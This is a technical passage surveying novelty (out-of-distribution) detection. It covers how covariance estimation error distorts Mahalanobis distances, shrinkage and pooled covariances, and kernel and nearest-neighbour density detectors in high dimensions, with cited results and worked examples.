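Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much detection suffers when the covariance matrix is estimated from too few examples. They studied chatbots, which sort each request into one of a fixed set of intents and need to notice requests that fit none of them. They trained a language model with 768 features on five examples per intent from the ROSTD dataset, then held the network fixed and varied the number of examples used to estimate the covariance matrix. The AUROC rose from 85.0% with 60 examples to 98.9% with 30,000, close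 to the 99.8% of a network trained on the full dataset. Most of the loss therefore came from the covariance estimate rather than the network's features.

The non-invertible covariance matrix that Talur and colleagues blame seems to be only part of the explanation. In their results, AUROC rose steeply up to about 400 examples and only modestly after that. But a covariance matrix estimated from 400 examples has a rank of at most 399, far below the 768 needed to invert it. The first few hundred examples probably helped by showing how the data vary in the directions that mattered for detecting these novel requests.

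### Why new inputs look too far away

With more than $d$ examples, $S$ normally has an inverse, but the resulting distances are misleading. The training examples themselves give no warning. Their average squared distance from the fitted mean is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}(h_i-\bar h)^\top S^{-1}(h_i-\bar h)=\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(S^{-1}(n-1)S\right)=\frac{n-1}{n}\,d,$$

which is almost exactly $d$, the value that the true mean and covariance would give.

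A new familiar input $h$ played no part in the fit. Its deviation $h-\bar h$ has covariance $(1+1/n)\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the true covariance and the $1/n$ comes from the error in the mean. For Gaussian data, the inverse of the sample covariance is too large on average:

$$\mathbb E\left[S^{-1}\right]=\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}\,\Sigma^{-1}\qquad(n>d+2).$$

The reason is that small variances have disproportionately large reciprocals. If an estimated variance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it is right on average, but its reciprocal averages 1.33 instead of 1. Combining the two facts gives the mean squared distance of a new familiar input:

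$$\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac{d\,(n-1)}{n-d-2}.$$

With $d=2000$ features and $n=5000$ examples, the mean squared distance is about 2,000 for training inputs and about 3,336 for new familiar inputs. If the mean and covariance were exact, the squared distance would follow a chi-square distribution with 2,000 degrees of freedom, and 5% of familiar inputs would lie above 2,105. The squared distances of new familiar inputs have a standard deviation of only about 136, so a designer who uses 2,105 as the threshold will flag practically all of them.

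When the Gaussian assumption holds, exact corrections exist. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) shows that the squared distances of training examples, multiplied by $n/(n-1)^2$, follow a beta distribution with parameters $d/2$ and $(n-d-1)/2$. A beta variable never exceeds one, so no training example can have a squared distance above $(n-1)^2/n$. Among ten measurements of a single feature, none can lie more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the sample mean, however extreme it is. The squared distances of new inputs follow a rescaled $F$ distribution, which has no upper limit. *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) gives the counterpart of this $F$ distribution for complex-valued data.

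*Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) describes a detector that applies the beta distribution to new inputs as well. It adds the new input to the sample, recomputes the mean and covariance, and compares the input's rescaled distance with the beta critical value. The comparison is fair because the new input has the same influence on the fit as every other example. Unlike a threshold from held-out scores, these corrections still require Gaussian features.

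### The threshold fails before the ranking does

Inflating every input's distance equally does not change the ranking, and AUROC depends only on how well the distances separate novel inputs from new familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with mean zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, and novel inputs follow the same distribution shifted by a vector of length $r$. With the exact covariance, the shift raises the mean squared distance by $r^2$, while the squared distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$.

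With an estimated covariance, the shift raises the mean by about $r^2/(1-d/n)$, since $S^{-1}$ is too large by that factor. The standard deviation grows faster, to about $\sqrt{2d}/(1-d/n)^{3/2}$, because the errors also make the weights uneven. With 2,000 features and 5,000 examples, the estimated variances along the principal axes of $S$ range from about 0.14 to 2.7, although every true variance is 1. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives a separation of about

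$$\frac{r^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\sqrt{1-\frac dn}.$$

For a small shift, estimation error therefore multiplies the separation by $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, which is 0.77 in this example. If familiar and novel inputs share the same true covariance and $r$ is the true Mahalanobis length of the shift, the same factor applies whatever that covariance is, because rescaling the features or mixing them linearly does not change the distance.

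The table applies these formulas to 2,000 features and a shift of length 8.

| Training examples | Mean squared distance of new familiar inputs | False alarm rate at the textbook 5% threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 10,040 | 100% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 3,336 | 100% | 71% |
| 20,000 | 2,222 | 95% | 75% |
| 50,000 | 2,083 | 37% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,004 | 6% | 76% |
| Exact mean and covariance | 2,000 | 5% | 76% |

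At 20,000 examples, the ranking has almost recovered, but the threshold is still useless. The textbook threshold works only when the excess in the mean distance, roughly $d^2/n$, is small compared with $\sqrt{2d}$. That takes many times $d^{3/2}$ examples, whereas the ranking needs only several times $d$.

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) encountered this problem when looking for defects in photographs of manufactured products. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, they used a network trained on ImageNet to extract features from pictures of intact items, then fitted a Gaussian to those features. They set the chi-square threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.3%. The actual rate was 99.8%, although the AUROC for the same features was about 92%.

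Adding altered copies of the training images, such as rotated ones, lowered the false alarm rate to 13.5% for a small network and 44.7% for a larger one. Both rates are still far above 0.3%, probably partly because altered copies of one photograph are not independent examples. Departures from the Gaussian shape may also have contributed.

### Simulations and image classifiers

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, studied the same problem by simulation. They drew training and test sets from one Gaussian with uncorrelated features and found that the test points lay much farther from the fitted model than the training points. With 2,000 features, they judged that a novel input would need an unsquared distance above 62 to stand out when the model was fitted to 5,000 examples, and above 50 when it was fitted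 to 20,000. The formulas give distances of $57.8\pm1.2$ and $47.1\pm0.8$, respectively, for new inputs from the training distribution, so nearly all of these inputs fall below those limits.

The minimum covariance determinant estimator, a common robust method, fits the covariance to the most compact part of the sample to keep outliers from distorting it. In Maciejewski and colleagues' simulation, it made matters worse by widening the gap between training and test points, even when there were more than five examples per feature, the usual rule of thumb for using it.

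Their numbers support a weaker claim than their conclusion that estimation error makes near-OOD inputs indistinguishable from familiar ones. For a shift of length 8, they measured the separation between novel and familiar test points with Welch's $t$ statistic, which was 39 with 5,000 training examples and 154 with 50,000. But this statistic also grows with the number of test points, and they describe drawing as many test points as training points. On that basis, the separation in standard deviations rose only from 0.78 to 0.97, close to the 0.77 and 0.98 that the formula predicts. Most of the apparent fourfold improvement therefore comes from the tenfold increase in test points.

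Even with the exact covariance, the AUROC is only 76%, because ordinary variation along 2,000 directions makes much of the shift hard to detect. A detector given the direction of the shift in advance would separate the groups almost perfectly.

Another of their simulations shows that a covariance estimate can help despite its errors. They gave 1,000 of the familiar features a correlation of 0.5 and left the novel features uncorrelated. With 20,000 examples, the $t$ statistic for the same shift rose from 95 to 1,278, or from about 1 standard deviation to 13. Novel inputs that break a strong correlation are far easier to detect than inputs that are only shifted.

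The ranking does collapse when $n$ approaches $d$. In a simulation with two familiar classes, 2,000 features and 1,000 examples per class, the Mahalanobis distance with a tied covariance had an AUROC near 50%. Subtracting the two class means leaves a matrix of rank at most 1,998, just below the number of features, so the rank argument only just applies and $\sqrt{1-d/n}$ is close to zero. The local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%.

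That comparison favours LOF because the simulated features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. LOF uses Euclidean distance, which is exactly right for such features, so it did not need a covariance estimate. With 10,000 examples per class, the Mahalanobis distance came close to LOF's result.

Maciejewski and colleagues also tested real features from two networks, one with 2,048 features trained on CIFAR-10 and one with 1,664 features trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC of several distances.

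| Familiar data | Novel images | Euclidean | Diagonal covariances | Tied covariance | Separate covariances | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% | 73.4% |

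No method was best in every test, and the number of examples does not explain how the methods ranked. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the tied covariance, which pools all ten classes, uses 50,000. Estimation error should reduce the separation by only about 2% with the tied covariance, but by about 23% with a separate matrix for each class. Yet with CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the separate matrices beat the tied one by almost eight points, and Euclidean distance, which needs no covariance, beat both. For these features, the shape of the classes and the direction in which the novel data differed evidently mattered more than sampling error.

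The number of examples does explain the gap between training and test images. For the CIFAR-10 network, the $t$ statistic for this gap averaged 40 with separate covariances and about 9 with each of the other three distances. Euclidean distance uses no covariance estimate, so its gap probably arises because the network had adjusted its features to the training images.

### Shrinkage

The usual remedy is to pull the estimate towards a simpler matrix that is always invertible. Shrinkage towards equal variances replaces $S$ with

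$$S_\rho=(1-\rho)S+\rho\,\bar\lambda I,\qquad \bar\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{tr}S}{d},$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The principal axes stay the same, but each variance $\lambda_i$ becomes $(1-\rho)\lambda_i+\rho\bar\lambda$. With $\rho=0.1$, a direction with no variation in the sample gets a tenth of the average variance instead of zero. At $\rho=1$, the Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs exactly as Euclidean distance does. Adding a constant to the diagonal of $S$, which statisticians call a ridge, has the same effect on the ranking as some choice of $\rho$.

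In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf proposed a way to choose $\rho$ from the training data alone. They minimize the expected squared error of the matrix, summed over its entries. Treating $\bar\lambda$ as known, the error of $S_\rho$ is $(1-\rho)(S-\Sigma)+\rho(\bar\lambda I-\Sigma)$. The first part averages to zero, so the expected squared error is $(1-\rho)^2\beta^2+\rho^2\alpha^2$, with

$$\beta^2=\mathbb E\lVert S-\Sigma\rVert^2,\qquad \alpha^2=\lVert\bar\lambda I-\Sigma\rVert^2.$$

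Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\rho^*=\frac{\beta^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2}.$$

The best shrinkage strength, $\rho^*$, is therefore the sampling error's share of the total. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated Gaussian features, half with variance 1.5 and half with variance 0.5. Then $\rho^*$ is 0.89 with 51 examples and 0.04 with 10,001. Ledoit and Wolf's estimator replaces $\alpha^2$ and $\beta^2$ with estimates from the sample.

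Talur and colleagues tested shrinkage with five training examples per intent, averaging over 20 random draws of the training set. They compared it with a diagonal covariance, which ignores all correlations, and with the energy score, which uses no covariance.

| Familiar requests | Examples in total | AUROC, unshrunk | Shrunk ($\rho=0.1$) | Diagonal | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD merged into 3 intents | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
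| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.1% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 95.0% |

Shrinkage helped most where examples were scarcest. With ten examples per intent, CLINC150 has 1,500 examples, about twice the number of features, and shrinkage made no difference (96.1% AUROC with and without it). The strength of the shrinkage hardly mattered, since Ledoit and Wolf's automatic choice gave almost the same AUROC as the fixed 0.1 on every dataset.

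The diagonal covariance did about as well as shrinkage in the smallest samples, so 15 or 25 examples apparently contain little usable information about correlations. Shrinkage mostly brought the Mahalanobis distance up to the level of the energy score. On SNIPS, the Mahalanobis distance led by 1.3 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation between draws of more than three points for both methods.

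CLINC150 also shows that the simulated results don't always carry over to real data. The simulated detector failed completely when it had about as many examples as features, but on CLINC150 the unshrunk distance still reached 94.3% with 750 examples and 768 features. The novel requests presumably differed from the familiar ones by much more than the simulated shift.

### Borrowing from other classes

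Shrinkage towards equal variances discards whatever is known about the shape of the data. When there are several classes, a better target is a tied covariance, pooled across all of them. Pooling raises the maximum rank from $N_c-1$ for a class with $N_c$ examples to $N-C$ for $N$ examples in $C$ classes, and it has no drawback if the classes have the same covariance.

Linderman and colleagues used a simulation as evidence that ImageNet classes differ in spread. They found larger differences between the covariance matrices of pairs of classes than between 1,000 matrices simulated from one common covariance. However, the simulation assumes Gaussian features. Heavy tails would also make sample covariances vary more, so they may explain part of the larger differences in the real data.

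Their alternative is a compromise between tied and separate matrices. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each class has its own covariance, but all these covariances come from a shared distribution centred on the tied matrix $\Sigma$. Leaving out a term for the uncertain class mean, the estimate for class $c$ is

$$\hat\Sigma_c=\frac{N_c}{N_c+m}\,S_c+\frac{m}{N_c+m}\,\Sigma,$$

where $S_c$ is the class's own covariance and $m$ measures the strength of the prior in examples. With $m=1000$, a class with 50 examples takes 95% of its estimate from the tied matrix, and a class with 5,000 takes 17%. The model reduces to the tied covariance as $m$ grows without limit and to separate matrices as $m$ approaches zero. Linderman and colleagues choose $m$ by maximizing the probability of the training data, so they need no novel examples. The score then uses a Student's $t$ distribution in place of the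 Gaussian, and its heavier tails allow for the remaining uncertainty about the covariance.

The full version of this model helped only when each class had plenty of data. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class and 512 features, it reached an AUROC of 90.6% on near-OOD images, compared with 89.8% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-100, with 500 images per class, the AUROC fell from 80.2% to 79.2%. On ImageNet, with about 1,280 images per class and 768 features, it fell from 80.0% to 70.7%.

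Using fewer principal components reduced the problem. The full model stopped improving on ImageNet beyond about 128 dimensions, while models with diagonal covariances kept improving. Linderman and colleagues suspect that a single number $m$ is too crude a prior for a large matrix, because it sets the same amount of borrowing in every direction. A diagonal model with a common factor that widens or narrows a whole class had the highest AUROC on near-OOD images for ImageNet, at 81.0%, but its AUROC on far-OOD images was 90.7%, lower than the 92.6% for the relative distance.

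Borrowing information from other classes matters most when some classes are rare. In long-tailed data, a few common classes supply most of the examples and many rare ones have only a handful each, as in data on diseases or animal species. In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) ask whether such data require special training methods or only a better distance measure. Using an ordinary classifier corrected for class frequencies, they compared four versions of the Mahalanobis distance on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

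| Features | Covariance | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Separate | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Original | Pooled | 45.4% | 54.8% |
| Unit length | Separate | 77.7% | 72.0% |
| Unit length | Pooled, with a ridge | 85.7% | 78.4% |

Pooling alone barely helped, although it directly addresses the rank problem. Most of the improvement came from scaling features to unit length. In these networks, rare classes had feature vectors 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those of common classes, so the original distance scored examples from rare classes as novel. After scaling, pooling added another six to eight points.

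On CIFAR-10, the repaired distance was still only slightly better than the energy score (85.1% AUROC), but on CIFAR-100 it led by five points. The repair helped less on a long-tailed set of 100 ImageNet classes, where it raised the same kind of classifier's AUROC from 52.9% to 63.5%. The answer to Peng and colleagues' question therefore depends on the dataset. A better distance made special training look less necessary on CIFAR, but on ImageNet several specially trained networks did much better with the same distance, the best reaching 88.3%.

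Pooling the covariance still leaves each rare class with a poorly estimated mean. Even with the exact covariance, a familiar input from a class with $N_c$ examples has a mean squared distance of $(1+1/N_c)d$ from the estimated class mean. With five examples and 512 Gaussian features, that is 614, compared with 512 if the mean were known exactly. A threshold that flags 5% of inputs from a common class would flag about 90% of inputs from this rare class, unless another class mean was closer. Dividing each class's squared distance by $1+1/N_c$ corrects for the error in the mean, and the Bayesian model with a tied covariance does nearly the same by widening each class's distribution. An AUROC averaged over all familiar inputs can hide the problem, because few of those inputs come from rare classes.

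### What shrinkage cannot repair

Even with unlimited data and an exact covariance estimate, the Mahalanobis distance might be the wrong score. It equals the Euclidean distance after whitening, which rotates and rescales the features until they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Every direction then has the same influence on the score, however little the familiar data vary along it.

In this example, 500 uncorrelated Gaussian features have exactly known variances, 100 for ten of them and 1 for the rest. Novel inputs differ from familiar ones by four standard deviations along one feature. The table shows the resulting rise in the mean squared distance, in standard deviations of that distance among familiar inputs.

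| Feature that shifts | Mahalanobis | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| One with variance 100 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| One with variance 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

Euclidean distance is much better in the first case and detects almost nothing in the second. The familiar data are identical in both, so we cannot use them to choose a distance. Shrinkage moves the score from the first column towards the second, which can help or hurt for reasons unrelated to sampling error. Ledoit and Wolf's formula does not address this, because it is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately and does not depend on the novel inputs.

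In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) varied the strength of shrinkage in a detector that used 77 numbers describing how a network's features change when parts of it are disabled. For a network trained on film reviews and tested on newsgroup posts, going from no shrinkage to full shrinkage raised AUROC from 86.8% to 90.8%. With random noise in place of the disabled parts, it rose from 83.0% to 90.7%. But AUROC fell from 89.1% to 88.1% when the novel inputs were scanned forms, and from 83.8% to 80.8% for another set of novel texts.

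Balachandran attributes the gains to the extra weight that whitening gives low-variance directions. In four of the tests, 86% to 94% of the squared shift was in the 10% of directions with the highest variance. The 10% with the lowest variance contained at most 0.5% of the squared shift but accounted for 9% to 27% of the separation in Mahalanobis distance.

This does not show that the low-variance directions did harm. They make up a tenth of the directions and supply 9% to 27% of the separation. If the variances were exact and the features Gaussian, each direction would add the same amount of noise after whitening, so the low-variance directions' share of the separation would roughly match or exceed their share of the noise. Dropping them would slightly reduce the separation. The improvement from shrinkage is better evidence that the high-variance directions should have had more weight, or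 that errors in the smallest variances added noise.

A more drastic option is to delete low-variance directions. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) keeps the directions that together hold 99% of the variance within classes, or 95% if the variance is spread over many directions. In tests on three large pre-trained image networks and four well-known datasets, with no further training of the networks, it had a higher AUROC than the plain Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

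The largest gains were on ImageNet, where the AUROC on far-OOD images rose by five to eight points. The other three datasets gained about one point at most. Sampling error can't explain this pattern, because a tied covariance over at most 768 features is almost exact when estimated from ImageNet's more than a million images. Deleting directions must have helped there because the novel images differed from the training images mainly along the directions that remained.

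Rippel and colleagues found the opposite for manufacturing defects. In one layer with 272 features, the full Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 96.7%. Keeping only the directions that hold 99% of the variance lowered it to 93.4%, while keeping only those that hold the remaining 1% gave 96.1%. Even the lowest 0.01% of the variance, about 16 directions, gave 89.6%. A scratch changes a photograph in ways that intact products almost never vary, so it shows up in the low-variance directions, which *ReMaD* deletes.

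Results for ordinary photographs also vary. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) examined the principal directions of CIFAR-10 features one at a time and found that those with the highest variance did least to separate CIFAR-100 images. Whitening therefore gave more weight to the useful directions. Li and colleagues improved detection of novel images on ImageNet with the opposite adjustment, moving the covariance towards the identity.

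A few examples of the expected novelty can settle the choice when familiar data cannot, because they supply the missing information about direction. Sehwag and colleagues fit a second Gaussian to one to five examples from each novel class. They score an input by its distance from the Gaussian fitted to familiar data minus its distance from the novel one. Because these examples are too few for an ordinary covariance estimate, they add altered copies of each image and apply shrinkage.

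## Estimating density without assuming a shape

Shrinkage and pooling make a fitted Gaussian more stable, but the result is still a Gaussian. Nonparametric estimators take the shape of the density from the training examples. Silverman's *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986) covers the two classic ones, kernel density estimation and the nearest-neighbour estimate. These estimators can follow clusters and gaps that a Gaussian misses, but the amount of data they need grows very quickly with the number of features.

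### Kernel density estimation

A kernel density estimate puts a small bump of probability on every training example and adds up the bumps. For $n$ examples $X_1,\dots,X_n$ with $d$ features, Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, defines it as an average over the examples:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}K_h(x-X_j),\qquad K_h(u)=h^{-d}\,K(u/h).$$

The kernel $K$ is the shape of the bump, often a standard normal density, and the bandwidth $h$ is its width. The estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth and only slightly on the kernel.

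Suppose the training set has six values of one feature: $-5$, $-4$, $-3$, $3$, $4$ and $5$. A familiar input has the value 3.5, and a novel one has the value 0, in the gap between the two clusters. The table gives the estimated density for three bandwidths, using a normal kernel.

| Bandwidth | At 4, a training value | At 3.5, familiar | At 0, novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.000005 | about $10^{-195}$ |
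| 1 | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.058 |

With a bandwidth of 0.1, each bump covers little more than its own example. The density at 3.5 is over 100,000 times lower than at a training value, so a threshold set from the training values will flag nearly every new input. The ranking is still correct, though, so a threshold set from held-out examples could fix the problem. With a bandwidth of 5, the bumps merge into a single peak in the gap. The novel input then gets a higher density than the other two, so any threshold that flags it will flag them too.

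Chen splits the error at a point $x$ into a systematic part, the bias, and a random part, which has a variance:

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{h^2}{2}\,\sigma_K^2\,\nabla^2p(x),\qquad \text{variance}\approx\frac{\mu_K\,p(x)}{nh^d}.$$

Here $\sigma_K^2$ and $\mu_K$ are constants that depend on the kernel, and $\nabla^2p$ is the sum of the second derivatives of the true density, which measures its curvature. A wider bandwidth increases the bias and reduces the variance. The best compromise is a bandwidth proportional to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, which gives an error proportional to $n^{-2/(d+4)}$.

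### The curse of dimensionality

No other estimator can improve on that exponent without stronger assumptions. Gerber and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing*, give the best possible rate for densities of smoothness $b$, which is roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. In the worst case, the error shrinks no faster than

$$n^{-b/(2b+d)}.$$

Statisticians call this the minimax rate because the estimator with the smallest worst-case error achieves it. At $b=2$ it equals the kernel estimate's rate, which *A quantile-copula approach to conditional density estimation* (2007) also describes as optimal for densities with bounded second derivatives.

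Halving the error therefore takes $2^{2+d/b}$ times as much data. With $b=2$, that is about 6 times as much in one dimension, 128 times in 10 and about 4.5 million billion times in 100. If the data really are Gaussian, halving the error of a fitted Gaussian takes about four times as much data in any number of dimensions, once there are enough examples to fit it. A smoother density would also need less data, only 16 times as much with $b=50$ in 100 dimensions, but a designer can hardly check from a finite sample that the density has 50 derivatives.

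In many dimensions, small neighbourhoods nearly always contain no training data. If familiar inputs are uniform over a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them has sides of 0.01 in one dimension, 0.63 in 10 and 0.955 in 100. An average over a region that large gives little information about the density at its centre.

The rate leaves out constants, so it does not give a sample size. The next table repeats a well-known calculation from Silverman's book. It shows how many examples from a standard normal distribution are needed to bring the density estimate's mean squared relative error at the peak below 0.1, with a normal kernel and the best bandwidth. That threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 32%.

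| Features | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 67 |
| 4 | 223 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 6 | 2,790 |
| 7 | 10,700 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 9 | 187,000 |
| 10 | 842,000 |

The 2,842 scans in the Alzheimer's collection would be enough for six features. By the same calculation, 20 features would require about 19 trillion examples, and image classifiers usually have hundreds or thousands of features.

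### Why the tails are worst

The table describes the peak of the density, but a novelty detector needs the tails. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate sets its threshold among the lowest densities that familiar inputs have, and these are the hardest to estimate. Dividing the standard deviation in Chen's formula by the density gives a relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu_K}{nh^d\,p(x)}},$$

which grows as $p(x)$ falls.

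Given 1,000 values from $N(0,1)$, we can estimate the density at a point from the share of values within 0.3 of it. About 236 values fall within 0.3 of 0, so the random error there is about 6%. Only about three fall within 0.3 of 3, where the error is 58%. Nine out of ten such sets of 1,000 values contain none within 0.3 of 4, so the estimate there is zero.

Smoothing also makes the estimate too high in the tails. The density curves upwards there, so the average over a window is higher than the value at its centre, by 12% at 3 and 24% at 4. This makes novel inputs look more familiar than they are.

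With ten independent $N(0,1)$ features, the density even at a typical familiar input is about 150 times lower than at the peak. With the bandwidth used for the table's last row, the squared relative random error is more than 100 times larger at such an input than at the peak.

The nearest-neighbour estimate avoids empty windows by widening each window until it holds $k$ examples. If $r_k(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest training example, and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, then

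$$\hat p(x)=\frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r_k(x)^d}.$$

This is a kernel estimate with a ball-shaped kernel and a bandwidth that varies with location. Its random error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ everywhere, but the wide windows in the tails increase the bias. With 1,000 values from $N(0,1)$ and $k=10$, the window around 4 reaches back to about 2.3, and the estimate there is 22 times too high. The estimate still falls steadily as $x$ moves outwards.

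### The nearest-neighbour detector

A detector can therefore use the distance $r_k(x)$ as the novelty score. Since $n$, $k$ and $V_d$ are the same for every input, a larger distance always means a lower estimated density. The choice of $k$ acts like a bandwidth. In the six-value example, the second-nearest training value is 0.5 away from the familiar input at 3.5 and 3 away from the novel input at 0. With $k=4$, the distances are 6.5 and 4, so the familiar input scores as more novel, because each cluster has only three examples. The same can happen to inputs from a rare class with fewer than $k$ training examples.

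*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied this score to network features scaled to unit length, with $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=1000$ for ImageNet. The table compares the average FPR95 of this score and the Mahalanobis distance on the same networks, after ordinary training or contrastive training, which pulls each class's features together.

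| Familiar data | Training | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | 63.2% | 38.5% |

These networks have 512 features for CIFAR-10 and 2,048 for ImageNet, far too many to estimate a density. Yet the nearest-neighbour score had the better average every time. In Maciejewski and colleagues' simulation, a neighbour-based score, the local outlier factor, also did better when examples were scarce.

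The nearest-neighbour detector did better on average, but not on every dataset. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance had the lower FPR95 on three of the five novel datasets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but did very badly on the other two. Part of the nearest-neighbour detector's advantage may also come from scaling the feature vectors. Without scaling, its FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 points higher, because familiar images had longer feature vectors and so lay far apart from one another. The original Mahalanobis detector does not scale features, and Müller and Hein later improved it a great deal by scaling alone.

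The nearest-neighbour detector is also weaker on near-OOD images. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on Swin-T, a transformer trained on ImageNet. The detector's FPR95 was 31.9% on photographs of plants, but 59.3% and 87.4% on the near-OOD sets NINCO and SSB-Hard. Their results for this detector on two other ImageNet networks are identical on every dataset, which is almost certainly a mistake, so their averages for it are unreliable.

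The method, which Sun and colleagues describe as free of distributional assumptions, assumes no shape for the familiar density. But its use of Euclidean distance between scaled features is an assumption about which differences matter. In their theoretical analysis, they also assume that novel inputs are spread evenly over the region where the familiar density is low and never appear elsewhere. Under that assumption, they prove that a threshold on $r_k$ makes the same decisions as a plug-in test that uses the nearest-neighbour density estimate. The proof holds no matter how inaccurate the estimate is, so it does not explain why the detector works with so many features.

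### A surface with fewer dimensions

One explanation is that the features do not fill the space. If familiar inputs lie along a curve in 512-dimensional space, the number of examples within a small distance $r$ of a point grows in proportion to $r$, as it would on a line, rather than to $r^{512}$. The relevant dimension is then the intrinsic dimension, which is 1 for a curve and 2 for a curved sheet.

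*Uniform Convergence Rate of the Kernel Density Estimator* (2018) makes this precise with a "volume dimension" $d_{\text{vol}}$, which describes how fast the probability of a small ball shrinks with its radius. For a fixed bandwidth, the largest random error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/h)}{n\,h^{2d-d_{\text{vol}}}}}.$$

The full dimension $d$ still appears in the formula, but mostly because it sets the units of density. For inputs spread evenly over a smooth surface, the smoothed density on the surface is also proportional to $h^{d_{\text{vol}}-d}$. Dividing the error by this density cancels $d$ and leaves a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{nh^{d_{\text{vol}}}}$, ignoring the logarithm.

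This helps only if the intrinsic dimension is very small. Even on a flat ten-dimensional surface, density estimation would require 842,000 examples by Silverman's calculation. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the estimates may still be inaccurate.

The explanation also covers only inputs on the surface, while many novel inputs lie off it, where the familiar density is zero. Given the exact surface, a detector could flag them all. The nearest-neighbour detector can flag them only if they are far from the surface compared with the usual distance between examples. Suppose 5,000 familiar inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional unit cube inside a larger space. Away from the edges, the nearest example is typically about 0.39 away. For a novel input 0.1 off the surface, that distance rises to about 0.40, an increase of 3%, while the distances for familiar inputs vary by about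 13%. Ten times as many examples would reduce the typical distance only to 0.31. This could be one reason near-OOD images are hard to detect.

### Ordering inputs without knowing their density

A second explanation is that a detector needs to rank inputs in the right order, and the order can be right even when the density estimates are very wrong. The nearest-neighbour estimate divides by $r_k^d$, so with 512 features, a distance that is 1% too long makes the estimated density 163 times too low. But if all distances are 1% too long, the order of the inputs stays the same.

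Suppose familiar inputs have 512 independent $N(0,1)$ features and the detector has 1,000 examples. With $k=10$, the estimated density at a typical familiar input is too low by a factor of more than $10^{60}$. But if novel inputs have a standard deviation of 1.1 in every direction, ranking inputs by $r_k$, the distance to the 10th nearest example, separates them from familiar inputs with an AUROC of about 98%. The exact likelihood ratio gives the same AUROC to the nearest percentage point.

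The example works because the difference is spread over all 512 features and adds up to a large gap in density. Ranking two inputs by density is easy when their densities differ by many orders of magnitude. If they differ by only 10%, the estimate has to be accurate to about 10%, apart from errors the two inputs share, and the curse of dimensionality applies again. Gerber and Polyanskiy show that deciding which distribution produced a group of inputs can take far less data than estimating a density, but this does not help a detector that judges one input at a time.

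A detector can also rank inputs correctly by density but wrongly by novelty. If the novel inputs had a standard deviation of 0.9, they would lie closer to the training examples than familiar inputs do, and the AUROC would fall to about 1%. The nearest-neighbour detector inherits this weakness from the low-density rule. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends distance-based methods for novelties in the extreme tails and uses a different method for rare ones inside the familiar region.

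### Working from 1% of the training data

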